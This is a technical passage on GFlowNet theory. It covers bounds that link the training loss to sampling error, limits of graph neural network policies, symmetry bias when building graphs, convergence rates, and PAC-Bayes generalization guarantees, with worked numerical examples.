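The coverage ratio is unnecessary if Z is fixed at its true value and the loss is an average over the sampler's own trajectories. Krichel, Malkin and colleagues (2024), in *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks*, derive a bound for this case. With Z = Z*, the TB log-imbalance is exactly the log-ratio of the forward and backward probabilities of a trajectory. Its average over the sampler's trajectories is the KL from P_F to Q. The square of an average is at most the average square, so this KL is at most the root of the expected TB loss. Pinsker's inequality then gives

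TV ≤ (1/√2) · (expected TB loss)^(1/4).

The two-object network with Z fixed at Z* has an expected loss of 0.48, so the bound is 0.59, compared with a true TV of 0.5. Computing this bound doesn't require any trajectory that ends in B. A sampler that leaves out half of the target must produce the other half twice as often as it should, and with the correct Z this excess appears on every trajectory that ends in A.

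The formula can fail when Z is learned. In the example, the expected loss of 0.0002 would give a "bound" of 0.08, about a sixth of the true TV. For any Z, the KL from P_F to Q equals the average log-imbalance over the sampler's trajectories plus log(Z*/Z), and the formula omits the second term. When Z fits those trajectories as well as possible, the average log-imbalance is zero, so the network underestimates log Z* by exactly the KL, which is 0.69 in the example. On problems small enough to compute Z*, comparing it with the learned Z can therefore reveal an omission that doesn't show up in the loss.

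Because of the fourth root, this bound guarantees a TV of 0.01 only if the expected loss is at most 0.00000004. A more direct argument gives a tighter bound when the expected loss is below 1/4. TV is the total excess probability that the sampler gives to the trajectories it produces too often. On a trajectory with a positive log-ratio h, the excess is P_F(τ) · (1 − e^(−h)), which is at most P_F(τ) · h. Summing these excesses shows that TV is at most the average log-ratio over the sampler's trajectories, with negative values counted as zero. This average is at most the square root of the expected TB loss, so an expected loss of 0.0001 is enough to guarantee a TV of 0.01.

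Krichel and colleagues use their inequality as a step toward bounding the loss on trajectories that come from the target, including ones the sampler seldom produces. If no trajectory has a loss above M, the average loss over target trajectories exceeds the average over the sampler's own by at most M times the TV. For the two-object network with Z = Z*, M is 172 and the bound is 102, while the true value is 86. The weak point is M, because the loss is a squared logarithm and has no upper limit unless something keeps the sampler's probabilities away from zero.

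A different bound allows training data from any source but still requires the normalized target. It comes from da Silva, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets*, by a team that overlaps with the one behind the perturbation theorem. In their setting, the training distribution picks a finished object and the backward policy supplies the trajectory. TV is then at most a constant times

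√[(1 + χ²) · average squared log-ratio],

where the log-ratio again compares P_F(τ) with π(x) · P_B(τ). The χ² divergence measures how far the training distribution is from choosing all objects with equal probability. Specifically, 1 + χ² is the average, over all objects, of the equal-chance probability divided by the training probability. It becomes very large if training neglects part of the space.

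Da Silva and colleagues conclude that a small loss doesn't ensure accuracy when the training distribution is far from uniform. They computed χ² for a problem in which the builder chooses 6 of 32 elements. For a training policy that almost never adds one of the elements, χ² was about 1,200, compared with 1.3 for a standard exploratory policy. The same average squared log-ratio therefore gives a bound about 23 times as large under the first policy. Sets containing that element make up less than a fifth of all sets, so a policy can visit most of the space and still have very poor coverage.

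The statement of the theorem doesn't give the constant, and it can't be the same for all problems. Suppose two special objects each have a quarter of the target probability and a million ordinary objects share the other half. The sampler is exact on the ordinary objects but gives the special ones probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, so TV is 0.2. If training picks all objects equally often, χ² is zero. Only two objects in a million contribute to the average squared log-ratio, and the root of that average is 0.0017. The constant must therefore be at least 117 here, and larger if there are more ordinary objects.

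Uniform training thus covers a concentrated target poorly. Hu and colleagues' ratio accounts for this because it compares the training distribution with the places of disagreement. For the same example, C is about 500,000, and their bound on the symmetric KL is 0.48, close to the true value of 0.44. Da Silva and colleagues caution that their result doesn't make uniform sampling the best way to train, since it leaves out how hard the loss is to minimize.

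### A large loss from an accurate sampler

None of these bounds works in the opposite direction, because a sampler can be almost perfect in TV and still have a very large loss somewhere. Lei and colleagues demonstrate this on a regular tree with g children per state and h levels, and therefore g^h leaves. A network has learned a reward of 1 on every leaf except one, whose reward is a tiny number ε. They then raise that leaf's reward to 1, which creates a new mode. Before any retraining, the sampler's TV is only about 1/g^h. The loss is zero on every trajectory except the one to the new mode, where it is (log ε)². The FM loss at that trajectory's last state and the DB loss at its last edge have the same value.

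With ε equal to one in a million, that loss is 191, and TV on the eight-leaf tree is 0.125. On a binary tree with 20 levels, which has about a million leaves, TV is about one in a million, but the loss on the new mode's trajectory is still 191. The loss was also 191 for object B, which held half of the target probability. The loss on a single trajectory depends on the ratio of its flow to the correct flow, not on how much of the target is missing.

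As ε approaches zero, the loss grows without limit, while TV never exceeds 1/g^h. The symmetric KL also grows without limit, but slowly, as roughly −log ε divided by the number of leaves. The loss observed in training depends on the training distribution. The sampler reaches the neglected leaf with probability about ε/g^h, so the expected loss on its own trajectories goes to zero as ε does. If the training method deliberately visits the leaf, the loss spikes suddenly.

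Lei and colleagues extend the result to any state graph and any set of reward increases. TV is at most the increases' share of the new total reward. The largest loss depends instead on the largest factor by which any object's reward rises. If the increases make up 1 percent of the new total and the largest factor is 1,000, TV is at most 0.01, while the largest loss is 48.

Their training runs showed similar spikes. They compared the largest TB loss in each batch with the sum of all the others. A single trajectory often dominated, generally more so on harder problems. On the four-dimensional grid of side 16, the largest spikes coincided with big swings in the training loss. On the grid of side 32, the collapsed TB and FM networks had fewer spikes because those networks seldom sampled trajectories from different reward regions.

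The extra flow, δ, that some implementations add to both sides of the balance condition can prevent such spikes. In the two-object network, adding a tenth of each object's reward would cut the loss on B's trajectory from 191 to 5.7 without changing the sampler at all. A capped loss therefore needs a weaker guarantee. Lei and colleagues prove that if the modified loss is at most c² everywhere, then

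TV ≤ (1 − exp(−2c)) · (1 + Δ/Z*),

where Δ is the sum of the added flows over all trajectories. A fixed δ counts once per trajectory, so on a graph with very many trajectories Δ can be far larger than Z*, which makes the bound vacuous. Their own training method adds flow only to the trajectories whose loss exceeds the current limit, and only as much as each one needs.

The table lists the main bounds together with the quantities that are normally out of reach on a large graph.

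| Bound | Assumes | Controls | Usually can't be computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues, TB | Log-imbalance at most c on every trajectory | TV | The largest log-imbalance over all trajectories |
| Lei and colleagues, DB and FM | Log-imbalance at most c on every edge or state, and at most L steps | TV, with c replaced by Lc | The largest log-imbalance over all edges or states |
| Hu and colleagues | Exact expected loss under the training distribution, and a finite coverage ratio | Symmetric KL | The coverage ratio and the occupancy factor |
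| Krichel and colleagues | Exact expected TB loss on the sampler's own trajectories, with Z = Z* | TV, and the loss on target trajectories if no loss exceeds M | Z* and M |
| da Silva and colleagues | Exact average squared log-ratio on training objects, with a normalized target | TV, up to a constant that depends on the problem | Z*, the constant and often χ² |

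## Theory: why training stops short of zero loss

How close the loss can get to zero in training depends on what the network can represent and where gradient descent stops. If the objects have symmetries, the sampler can match the wrong target even when the loss reaches zero.

### What graph networks cannot tell apart

GFlowNets that build graphs, such as molecules, often choose the next step with a graph neural network (GNN). A GNN starts with features for each node, such as the type of atom. Each layer updates every node's features by combining them with those of its neighbors, regardless of the neighbors' order. The final features, called the node's embedding, describe the node and its surroundings. The policy then scores a possible new edge using the embeddings of the two nodes it would join.

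The Weisfeiler–Leman test (1-WL) is an older procedure that does much the same with colors. It checks whether two graphs are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the names of their nodes. Nodes with the same features start with the same color. After each round, two nodes still share a color only if they shared one before and their neighbors had the same colors in the same numbers. If the color counts of the two graphs ever differ, the graphs are not isomorphic. If the number of colors stops growing first, the test is inconclusive. A standard GNN cannot distinguish anything that this test leaves with the same colors.

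In a ring of six identical nodes, each node has two neighbors that look just like it, so all six always keep the same color. Six of the nine possible new edges join nodes two steps apart and divide the ring into a triangle and a pentagon, while the other three join opposite nodes and divide it into two squares. The GNN gives all nine edges the same score, so it creates a triangle and a pentagon with probability 2/3 whatever the rewards are.

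Da Silva and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Suppose the state graph is a tree and, at some state, the test cannot distinguish two possible new edges. If the total reward reachable through each edge is different, no GFlowNet with a standard GNN policy can match the target exactly. The theorem requires a tree because, in other state graphs, flow arriving by a different route might make up the difference.

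In their illustration, the two edges lead to finished objects with rewards of 4 and 8. The state should send 4 units of flow one way and 8 the other, but the policy has to send 6 each way. If these are the only two objects, each has probability 1/2 instead of 1/3 and 2/3, so TV is 1/6. The network can still adjust Z, its estimate of the total flow, but the best value on its own samples, about 11.3, leaves log-imbalances of 0.347 and −0.347. The average squared log-imbalance is then 0.12, and training can't reduce it further.

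An experiment confirmed the limit in four test cases. In each, the starting graph had eight nodes with three neighbors each, and the two possible new edges led to non-isomorphic graphs with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. The standard GNN policy's error stayed at 0.4 throughout training. The paper calls this the L1 error, but a sampler that gives both graphs probability 1/2 has an L1 error of 0.8 and a TV of 0.4, so the reported figure is the TV.

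The limit doesn't apply when the objects are trees, because 1-WL can distinguish any two non-isomorphic trees. Da Silva and colleagues prove that if every state is a tree and every step adds one edge, a GFlowNet with a GNN policy can approximate any distribution over the finished trees, provided the GNN has enough layers and the part that turns embeddings into scores is large enough. For trees with up to n nodes, 2n − 1 layers suffice, which means 39 layers for 20 nodes. The GNN in the eight-node experiment used three layers.

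### Ways around the limit

Da Silva and colleagues propose look-ahead GFlowNets, which also score each step using embeddings of the graph it would produce. In the ring, adding an edge between nodes two steps apart leaves one node adjacent to both ends of the edge, while adding an edge between opposite nodes doesn't. The test can therefore distinguish the two resulting graphs even though it couldn't distinguish the edges. In the eight-node experiment, the look-ahead policy matched the target. However, the network has to process every possible next graph, so the computation per step grows in proportion to the number of choices. Look-ahead also doesn't help if the test can't distinguish the resulting graphs.

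A policy can also depend on the path it took to a state. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (Da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou, 2026) gives each node an extra number that records when it gained its edges. In one test, a standard GNN policy couldn't distinguish two possible next edges, although their nodes had gained earlier edges at different times. It could only sample the two outcomes equally often, while the policy with the extra number fitted every split of the reward tried, from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1. The extra number wouldn't help in the eight-node experiment, because the decisive choice there is the first step, when there is no earlier path to record.

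*Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) describes a third remedy, giving each node a random number as an extra feature so that otherwise identical nodes have different features. For any target over graphs built edge by edge, some GNN policy with these features approximates the target arbitrarily closely, with probability arbitrarily near 1 over the draw of the random numbers. This result concerns what a network can represent, and the paper leaves a thorough study of the practical benefits to later work.

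Networks can also be too limited for reasons unrelated to graphs. In another experiment with the path-dependent method, the builder moved along a line of 16 positions and could stop at any of them. The target had four peaks, and a policy whose scores were proportional to the position number missed them completely. A larger ordinary network could represent this target, but enlarging a standard GNN does not help with the ring of six nodes.

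### Steps that lead to the same graph

When a GFlowNet builds a molecule, the numbering of the atoms doesn't matter, but the network's actions refer to particular nodes, so several actions can produce the same structure. For example, attaching a fourth node to any corner of a triangle gives the same graph, so there are three equivalent forward actions but only one backward action, which removes the new node. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (Ma, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard training code treats the three forward actions as separate edges of the state graph. Each must then match the whole backward flow, which makes the total forward flow three times too large.

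Kim, Lee and Oh (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets*, work out how this affects the samples. In a small example, a graph starts as one node, and each step attaches one new node until there are four. The result is either a star, with one node joined to the three others, or a path. Both have a reward of 1, so each should have probability 1/2. The backward policy removes one of the end nodes at random.

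| | Star | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Forward action sequences that build it | 2 | 4 |
| Backward action sequences that take it apart | 12 | 8 |
| Probability of each backward sequence | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| Ways to rearrange the nodes without changing the graph | 6 | 2 |
| Probability at zero loss | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The zero-loss theorem requires that the backward probabilities of an object's trajectories add up to 1. Here zero loss matches each forward sequence with a single backward sequence. For the star, the sum covers only 2 of the 12 backward sequences, so Z times the star's probability is 2/12, or 1/6. For the path, the corresponding product is 4/8, or 1/2. The learned Z is therefore 2/3 instead of 2, and the path is three times as likely as the star. TV is 0.25 even though the loss is zero on every action sequence. The network's architecture doesn't cause this error, since both objects are trees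 and a GNN can represent the correct policy.

The sums 1/6 and 1/2 are each one divided by the graph's number of symmetries, meaning the ways to rearrange its nodes that leave the graph unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that any GFlowNet that builds graphs node by node will, at zero loss, sample each graph x in proportion to R(x) divided by the number of symmetries of x. Multiplying the reward by that number corrects this. In the example, the rewards become 6 and 2, and the sampler then produces both shapes equally often. The correction assumes that the network gives equivalent actions equal probabilities, which an ordinary GNN does automatically. Random node features would break this assumption for any single draw.

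Kim and colleagues tested the prediction on the 112 connected graphs with six identical nodes, all with a reward of 1. Without the correction, the network learned a Z of 26,706 instead of 112. There are 26,704 connected graphs on six named nodes, so the network had learned to sample named graphs almost perfectly instead of the unnamed graphs it was meant to sample. Among named graphs, the complete graph counts once, because renaming its nodes changes nothing, while a graph with no symmetry counts 720 times. A perfect sampler of named graphs would therefore produce the complete graph about 1/240 as often as it should. With the corrected reward, the learned Z was 112 and the probabilities were uniform.

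This experiment also separates the symmetry problem from the limits of GNNs. The researchers gave the network the length of the shortest path between the two ends of each possible edge. In a ring of six nodes, this length is 2 for some pairs and 3 for others, so it distinguishes edges that 1-WL cannot. When they left this feature out, the probabilities of graphs reached from a state with indistinguishable edges had much larger errors.

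An alternative to correcting the reward is to find the equivalent actions at every step and add up their probabilities. Comparing the resulting graphs directly is exact but slow, so Ma and colleagues compared numerical fingerprints of the graphs instead. They tested the fingerprints on about 2.5 million pairs of a graph and an action, using graphs with up to seven nodes of two colors. A fingerprint based on 1-WL alone misidentified the equivalent actions in 40 percent of cases, while one that combined random walks with edge features failed in only 38 cases in total. Correcting the reward takes less computation, because it needs only one count of symmetries per finished graph. With DB, however, Kim and colleagues found that correcting the reward took more training than correcting each step, because the intermediate flows receive no direct correction.

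The bias matters for molecules, which are often symmetric. Kim and colleagues report that 18 percent of the molecules in the ZINC250k data set have at least four symmetries. When the builder joins fragments instead of single atoms, symmetric fragments appear too often because they offer several equivalent places to attach the next piece. In 5,000 sampled molecules, the uncorrected network used cyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms, 5,220 times, while the corrected network used it 1,042 times. Yet the average reward of the best molecules rose only from 0.941 to 0.952 with the correction, so the bias would have been hardly noticeable from rewards alone.

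A check of the sampler's probabilities can also miss this mistake. A common way to estimate an object's probability is to average the ratio of forward to backward probability over trajectories that end in it. In the four-node example, this ratio is 1.5 for both the star and the path if we ignore symmetries, so the estimates are proportional to the rewards even though the samples are split 25 to 75. Dividing each ratio by the object's number of symmetries gives the true probabilities, 0.25 and 0.75. The mistake is easy to spot here because a probability can't exceed 1, but in a large problem all the estimates would be tiny.

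Graphs whose nodes all have different labels, such as the variables in a causal graph, avoid both problems if the network receives the labels as features. Every node then starts with its own color, and no rearrangement of the nodes leaves the graph unchanged. Even without symmetry, some training objectives allow zero loss with the wrong target because they don't tie the flow at a finished object to its reward.

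### Errors that don't affect the gradient

Even with the right loss, gradient descent only finds a point where the gradient is close to zero. Hu and colleagues ask how accurate the sampler is at such a point. The log-imbalances form a long list of numbers, one for each state, edge or trajectory. A small change to one network parameter shifts the whole list in a particular pattern. Combinations of these patterns give every shift that the network can make with small changes to its parameters.

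The current list of log-imbalances splits into two parts. The first is the combination of patterns closest to the list, measured by the average squared difference under the training distribution. The second is the remainder, which Hu and colleagues call the tangent residual. The gradient of the loss is the average of each log-imbalance times its derivatives with respect to the parameters. The residual is uncorrelated with these derivatives, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. When the gradient is zero, any remaining imbalance is the tangent residual.

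In the simple example with rewards 4 and 8, the GNN has to choose each object with probability 1/2, so log Z is the only effective parameter, and changing it shifts both log-imbalances equally. At the best Z, these are 0.347 and −0.347. No equal shift brings them closer to zero on average, so the gradient is zero and the whole imbalance is residual.

For a tabular model, which stores a separate number for every choice instead of using a neural network, Hu and colleagues prove that the residual is always zero. This is surprising for TB, because there can be more trajectories than parameters. For instance, filling in four bits in any order gives 384 trajectories but only 216 edges. The proof uses the fact that a trajectory's log-imbalance is log Z plus one term per step. For each state, we compute the average sum of the remaining terms under the current policy. Each step then has a surplus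 or shortfall relative to that average. Changing the steps' scores by these amounts, and log Z by the overall average, shifts every trajectory's log-imbalance in proportion to its current value. Moving the parameters a little in the opposite direction therefore shrinks all the imbalances together, so training can't get stuck while any remain on the training distribution.

The main theorem combines this split with the coverage bound from the previous section:

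symmetric KL ≤ K · (√C · ε + (M/λ) · gradient norm).

K and C are again the occupancy factor and the coverage ratio. The residual level, ε, is the largest root-mean-square residual over the range of parameters considered. M is an upper limit on the average sensitivity of the log-imbalances to the parameters where the sampler and target disagree. λ is a lower limit on the average squared shift in the log-imbalances on the training distribution per unit of parameter change, taken over every direction of change that affects them there. It measures how well training can detect changes in the parameters.

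In the example with rewards 4 and 8, the gradient is zero, K is 1/3 and C is 1, so the bound is 0.347/3, or 0.116, which is exactly the true symmetric KL.

A small gradient is much less informative when λ is small. The network from the previous section should produce A and B equally often but produces B only once in a million draws. If it is a tabular model with one parameter for the log-odds of B and one for log Z, trained on its own samples, the residual is zero and, with the best Z, the gradient norm is only 0.000014. The symmetric KL is still 6.9, although we might easily mistake such a small gradient for convergence. The gradient is small because changing the log-odds strongly affects B's trajectory, which training almost never includes, and hardly affects A's. This makes λ about one in a million, so the theorem gives a bound of about 17. If 1 percent of the training trajectories were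 random, with half of those ending in B, the gradient norm would rise to about 0.1.

### How fast training converges

The same split leads to convergence rates. Hu and colleagues show that twice the expected loss is at most ε² plus the squared gradient norm divided by λ. While the loss is well above the residual level, the gradient therefore can't be small, and each step makes progress. With step sizes that shrink in proportion to one over the number of steps, the expected loss after T steps is of order

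ε² + 1/T,

and the expected symmetric KL is of order

ε + 1/√T.

Reducing the second part of the KL tenfold thus takes about a hundred times as many steps, and the first part remains however long training runs. These rates hold for the final network and for all three standard losses. They leave out constants that depend on the problem, so we can't use them to calculate how many steps a particular task needs.

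The theorems assume, as is usual for stochastic gradient descent, that the loss is smooth and that gradient estimates are correct on average with limited noise. They also require several conditions specific to GFlowNets to hold throughout training.

| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | K and C stay below fixed limits | Training neglects a region that the sampler misses |
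| Conditioning | λ stays above a fixed positive number | Some choices almost never occur in training |
| Residual | The residual stays below a fixed level, ε | The network cannot represent the necessary corrections |
| Drift | Changes in the training distribution undo only part of each step's progress | The training distribution shifts too quickly as the policy changes |

The drift condition matters because a step that reduces the loss on the current samples may also make the policy generate more of the trajectories where the loss is high. Hu and colleagues multiply the loss's sensitivity to the training distribution by how fast that distribution changes with the parameters, then divide by √λ. The result must be below 1. Mixing in samples from a fixed distribution reduces the sensitivity, but making them 10 percent of the training data guarantees a reduction of only about 5 percent, and halving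 the sensitivity takes 75 percent. Exploration may help more by raising λ, as in the example with A and B.

A backward policy that learns from the same loss needs no extra condition. If it learns from a separate criterion, its changes must eventually shrink faster than 1/t for the loss to approach the residual level, where t is the number of steps so far. To keep the rates above, the changes must shrink at least as fast as 1/t^1.5.

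Hu and colleagues acknowledge that coverage, conditioning and drift all need further verification in practice, especially for neural networks. They give sufficient conditions for parts of the theory, such as limits on the size of the log-imbalances, but these conditions are also assumptions about the network. The residual is also hard to measure. If we estimate it by checking how well the derivatives explain the log-imbalances on a sample of trajectories, the fit will often be perfect, because a network usually has far more parameters than the sample has trajectories. The estimated residual would then be zero, whatever its true value.

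Yu had earlier derived convergence rates for two nonstandard losses. The FM loss is the squared difference between the two flows, and the DB loss is the squared difference between their ratio and 1. With a fixed backward policy and bounded gradients, the smallest expected squared gradient norm over T training steps falls as 1/√T for FM and as 1/T^(1/3) for DB. Yu attributes the slower rate for DB to division by small backward probabilities, which makes the gradient estimates noisy.

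These rates don't carry over to the standard losses, which weight errors very differently. If a flow is a million times too small, the squared log-ratio is 191, but the squared difference between the ratio and 1 is only about 1. If a flow is 100 times too large, the values are 21 and 9,801. Yu's theorems also don't establish how accurate the sampler is once the gradient is small. Hu and colleagues address that question through λ, the residual and the coverage ratio.

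A small residual is easiest to achieve on a narrow training distribution. A large network trained repeatedly on a few thousand trajectories may be able to fit all of them exactly, making the loss and the residual zero on that set. But the theorem then gives no bound unless the set includes every trajectory on which the sampler and the target disagree.

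## Theory: statistical guarantees for unseen trajectories

The bounds in the last two sections use the expected loss under the training distribution. In practice, we measure the loss on a finite sample of trajectories, often the same ones used to train the network. Hu and colleagues point out that good coverage alone doesn't justify substituting the measured loss for the expected loss. An accurate measurement also doesn't make up for poor coverage. The two-object network, for example, misses half the target even though its expected loss is tiny.

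A GFlowNet generalizes if it has a low loss, or a low distribution error, on trajectories outside its training sample. These may be new draws from the training distribution, some of which may lead to objects missed in training, or trajectories that the training distribution never produces. Statistical learning theory mainly offers guarantees for new draws.

### A definition and a first bound

Krichel and colleagues formally define generalization for TB training in which each update uses one trajectory from the current policy. After n updates, the training loss is the final network's average loss over all n training trajectories. The GFlowNet generalizes if, with high probability, its expected loss under some test distribution is at most a function of the training loss, n and the test distribution. The function is useful if it falls as n grows and as the training loss falls. The definition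 is permissive by itself, because if no loss can exceed M, the constant function M satisfies it. The strength of a guarantee therefore depends on how small the function is and which test distribution it covers.

Their first bound assumes that the trajectories are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which also serves as the test distribution. If no loss exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

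expected loss ≤ measured loss + 2 · (Rademacher complexity) + M · √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

The Rademacher complexity measures how easily the network could fit noise. We label each trajectory +1 or −1 at random and measure how strongly the losses correlate with these labels for the network that matches them best. A second version of the bound uses the pseudodimension, d, roughly the largest number of trajectories whose losses the network can put above or below set thresholds in every combination. The complexity term is then of order M · √(d · log(n/d)/n).

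Both versions are weak for realistic networks. The pseudodimension of a neural network is typically at least comparable to its number of weights. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units has more than 32,000 weights, so with 30,000 trajectories the complexity term is too large for the bound to be informative. The last term can also be large, because M is an upper bound on a squared logarithm. If M is 191, the loss on object B in the two-object network, this term is 1.35 for 30,000 trajectories and 95 percent confidence, compared with an expected TB loss of 0.04 for the network that starts with 0 too often.

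Krichel and colleagues themselves call the independence assumption unrealistic, since a GFlowNet usually trains on trajectories sampled from a perturbed version of its own policy, which changes during training. Their bound for target trajectories, described earlier, avoids the assumption but requires knowing the true total reward.

Yu instead estimates how many trajectories are enough for a TV of at most ε. Up to a constant, the answer is

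|S| · L · log(|S|/δ)/ε²,

where |S| is the number of states and L the maximum trajectory length. The theorem assumes that at every training iteration each state has a probability of at least c/|S| of appearing in a trajectory, for some constant c. For strings of 120 bits, the formula asks for more than 10³⁶ trajectories, while the experiment by Whitammer and colleagues used 800,000. A requirement that grows with the number of states is what we would expect for a table that learns every state separately. It gives the network no credit for guessing the flow at states it hasn't visited.

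### Small changes in the reward

In supervised learning, an algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes its predictions, and stable algorithms generalize well. Krichel and colleagues adapt this idea by changing the reward function instead of a training example. They call a GFlowNet β-stable if changing every reward by less than ε changes the probability of every trajectory by less than βε.

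The stability proof assumes that training reaches the global minimum of the TB loss, that the backward policy is fixed and uniform, and that the two reward functions have the same total, Z*. At zero loss, a trajectory τ that ends in x has probability R(x) · P_B(τ)/Z*. Only R(x) differs between the two samplers, and by less than ε, so the probability of τ changes by less than ε · C/Z*, where C is the largest backward probability of any trajectory. On the eight-leaf tree, C is 1 and Z* is 8. Raising one string's reward from 1 to 1.1 and lowering another's from 1 to 0.9 changes each string's probability by 0.0125.

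The assumption of equal totals excludes some of the most damaging changes to the reward. Suppose one object has a reward of 1 and a million others have a reward of 10⁻⁹ each. Adding 10⁻⁶ to every reward roughly doubles the total and lowers the first object's probability from 0.999 to 0.5.

Even when the old and new rewards have the same total, the result limits the change in each trajectory's probability but not the TV. Suppose a million objects each have a reward of 10⁻⁶, and we raise half of the rewards by 90 percent and lower the other half by 90 percent. Each object's probability changes by less than one in a million, but the TV between the old and new targets is 0.45.

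The theorem also doesn't involve a training sample. It describes how the exact solution depends on the reward, and exact enumeration of the objects would be just as stable. It doesn't address whether a network that has seen part of the space gets the rest right.

### An item that never appears in training

A counterexample in da Silva and colleagues' work on generalization shows that a network can have access to most of the space and still learn the wrong distribution. The task is to start with an empty set and add items from a list of W until the set contains T of them. The reward of a finished set is the exponential of the sum of its items' utilities. The training policy may add any item except item 1.

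The training policy can reach every set of T items chosen from the other W − 1. Their share of all sets is

C(W − 1, T)/C(W, T) = 1 − T/W,

where C(W, T) is the number of ways to choose T items from W. With T = 6, the share is 81.25 percent for W = 32 and 90.6 percent for W = 64. For any share below 100 percent, a long enough list exceeds it.

The training data contain no information about the utility of item 1. Suppose W is 32 and all other items have a utility of 0. The sets that contain item 1 should make up 39 percent of the samples if its utility is 1, and 8 percent if its utility is −1. The training data are identical in the two cases, so no training method can distinguish between them. The sampler's TV is therefore at least 0.15 in one of the cases, whatever share it gives these sets.

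The TB loss doesn't constrain that share. Suppose a network samples the sets without item 1 in the right proportions but adds item 1 in a fraction f of its runs. This multiplies the probability of every training trajectory by 1 − f, and the network can compensate by dividing its estimate of Z by 1 − f. The loss is then zero on all training trajectories for any f below 1. With 64 items of equal utility, the correct f is 0.094. A network that never adds item 1 has a TV of 0.094, while one that adds it in 99 percent of runs has a TV of about 0.9. How often the network adds item 1 depends on its initial weights and on how it extrapolates from the other items.

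Da Silva and colleagues tested this on two problems, where the network built sets of six from 32 items and from 64 items. The network had two layers of 64 units and trained for 1,500 epochs with batches of 128 trajectories. In both problems, the network trained without item 1 failed to learn the target distribution. Standard training succeeded in both. It used an ε-greedy policy, which follows the network most of the time and otherwise takes random steps.

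The 81.25 and 90.6 percent are the shares that the restricted policy could reach, although the paper calls them "visited". If each epoch was one batch, a run included at most 192,000 of the about 75 million sets of six from 64 items, so neither training method could have visited more than 0.26 percent of them. The successful network must therefore have generalized to nearly all of the space.

It could do so because the log-reward of a set is a sum over its items. If the trajectories were spread evenly, each item appeared in about 18,000 of them, which is plenty to learn that item's utility. So the experiment is also evidence that a GFlowNet can learn from a tiny sample when the rewards follow a simple pattern and the sample covers every part of it.

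### PAC-Bayes bounds

Da Silva and colleagues then use the PAC-Bayes method (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") to derive the first bounds for GFlowNets that are both computable from data and not vacuous.

Suppose we fix a network before seeing any data and measure an error between 0 and 1 on 12,000 independent draws. With 95 percent confidence, its true average error exceeds the measured average by at most 0.011. If we instead use the draws to pick the best of a million networks, the chosen network's measured error may be low partly by luck. We then need a margin of 0.026 for the bound to hold for all million networks at once with the same confidence. The margin grows slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, but a neural network has a continuum of possible weights, so we can't count the candidates.

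PAC-Bayes replaces the count with two probability distributions over the network's weights. The prior, ρ₀, must not depend on the data used to compute the bound. The posterior, ρ, may depend on that data in any way and needn't come from Bayes' rule. The bound holds even if the prior is a poor guess, but it loosens as KL(ρ‖ρ₀) grows, which measures how far training moved the posterior from the prior. If the prior gives a million networks equal probability and the posterior picks one, the KL is the logarithm of a million, as in the counting argument. The guarantee applies to the average error of networks drawn at random from the posterior, not to one fixed network.

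The TB loss has no upper limit, so it doesn't suit the standard version of the method. Da Silva and colleagues instead bound the flow consistency in sub-graphs (FCS), the average TV between sampler and target when both are restricted to small random sets of objects. FCS always lies between 0 and 1. With m trajectories kept out of the prior, the penalty is

η = [KL(ρ‖ρ₀) + log(2√m/δ)]/m,

and with probability at least 1 − δ,

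true FCS ≤ measured FCS + the smaller of √(η/2) and η + √(η · (η + 2 · measured FCS)).

The table shows the bound for m = 12,000, 95 percent confidence and a measured FCS of 0.05. These are illustrative values, not results from the paper.

| KL from posterior to prior | Bound on the true FCS |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.70 |
| 24,000 | above 1, so vacuous |

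A prior chosen without data usually makes the KL far too large. If the prior and posterior are Gaussians with the same variance, the KL is the squared distance between their centers divided by twice the variance. With the researchers' prior variance of 10⁻⁶, moving each of 33,000 weights by 0.001 gives a KL of 16,500. Training from a random start moves weights much further.

The remedy, which earlier work developed for image classifiers and other networks, is to learn the prior from part of the data. Da Silva and colleagues drew 30,000 independent trajectories from a fixed distribution and proceeded in three steps:

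1. They used 60 percent of the trajectories (18,000) to learn the center of the prior by minimizing the TB loss.
2. They used all 30,000 to learn the posterior's center and variances by minimizing the bound, with the TB loss standing in for FCS because FCS is numerically unstable to train on.
3. They evaluated the bound on the 12,000 trajectories that the prior had not used.

They did this for sets, bags (sets that allow repeated items), sequences with additive rewards, and SIX6, a task with eight-letter DNA strings whose rewards come from laboratory measurements of how strongly a human protein binds to them. The bounds were non-vacuous on all four tasks, and the paper calls them remarkably tight. It gives their values only in a bar chart whose scale ends at 0.8.

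Most of the learning in this procedure happens in the prior, because the posterior can't move far from it without a large KL penalty. The 12,000 remaining trajectories therefore act much like a test set. An ordinary test on 12,000 independent measurements would give a margin of 0.011 for a single network, with no KL term. The advantage of PAC-Bayes is that the final network can also learn from those trajectories.

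The published margin also looks too small. The proof relies on a theorem about averages of independent terms, but the FCS terms aren't independent, because each compares a set of several objects and these random sets share trajectories. A safe version would divide m by the number of objects in each set. With eight objects per set, 12,000 trajectories give 1,500 independent sets. At a KL of 1,000, the margin then rises from 0.21 to 0.58. The corrected bounds needn't be vacuous, but their tightness depends on the set size and the KL.

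### What the certificate covers

A low FCS under the training distribution doesn't guarantee a low TV. In the earlier example with two special objects and a million ordinary ones, the sampler is wrong only on the special objects, and its TV is 0.2. If the bound uses sets of eight objects drawn uniformly, only about 16 sets in a million contain a special object, so the FCS is below 0.00002. Drawing the objects from the target would expose the error, but we don't have samples from the target.

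The certificate also can't detect errors in places its trajectories never reach. Suppose all 30,000 trajectories in the set problem come from the policy that never adds item 1. A network that samples the other sets in the right proportions has an FCS of zero on them, because FCS rescales the probabilities within each small set. In the best case, the PAC-Bayes bound would be below 0.01, but the TV could still be 0.9. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees a low FCS only on new draws from the same distribution, and none of those contains item 1.

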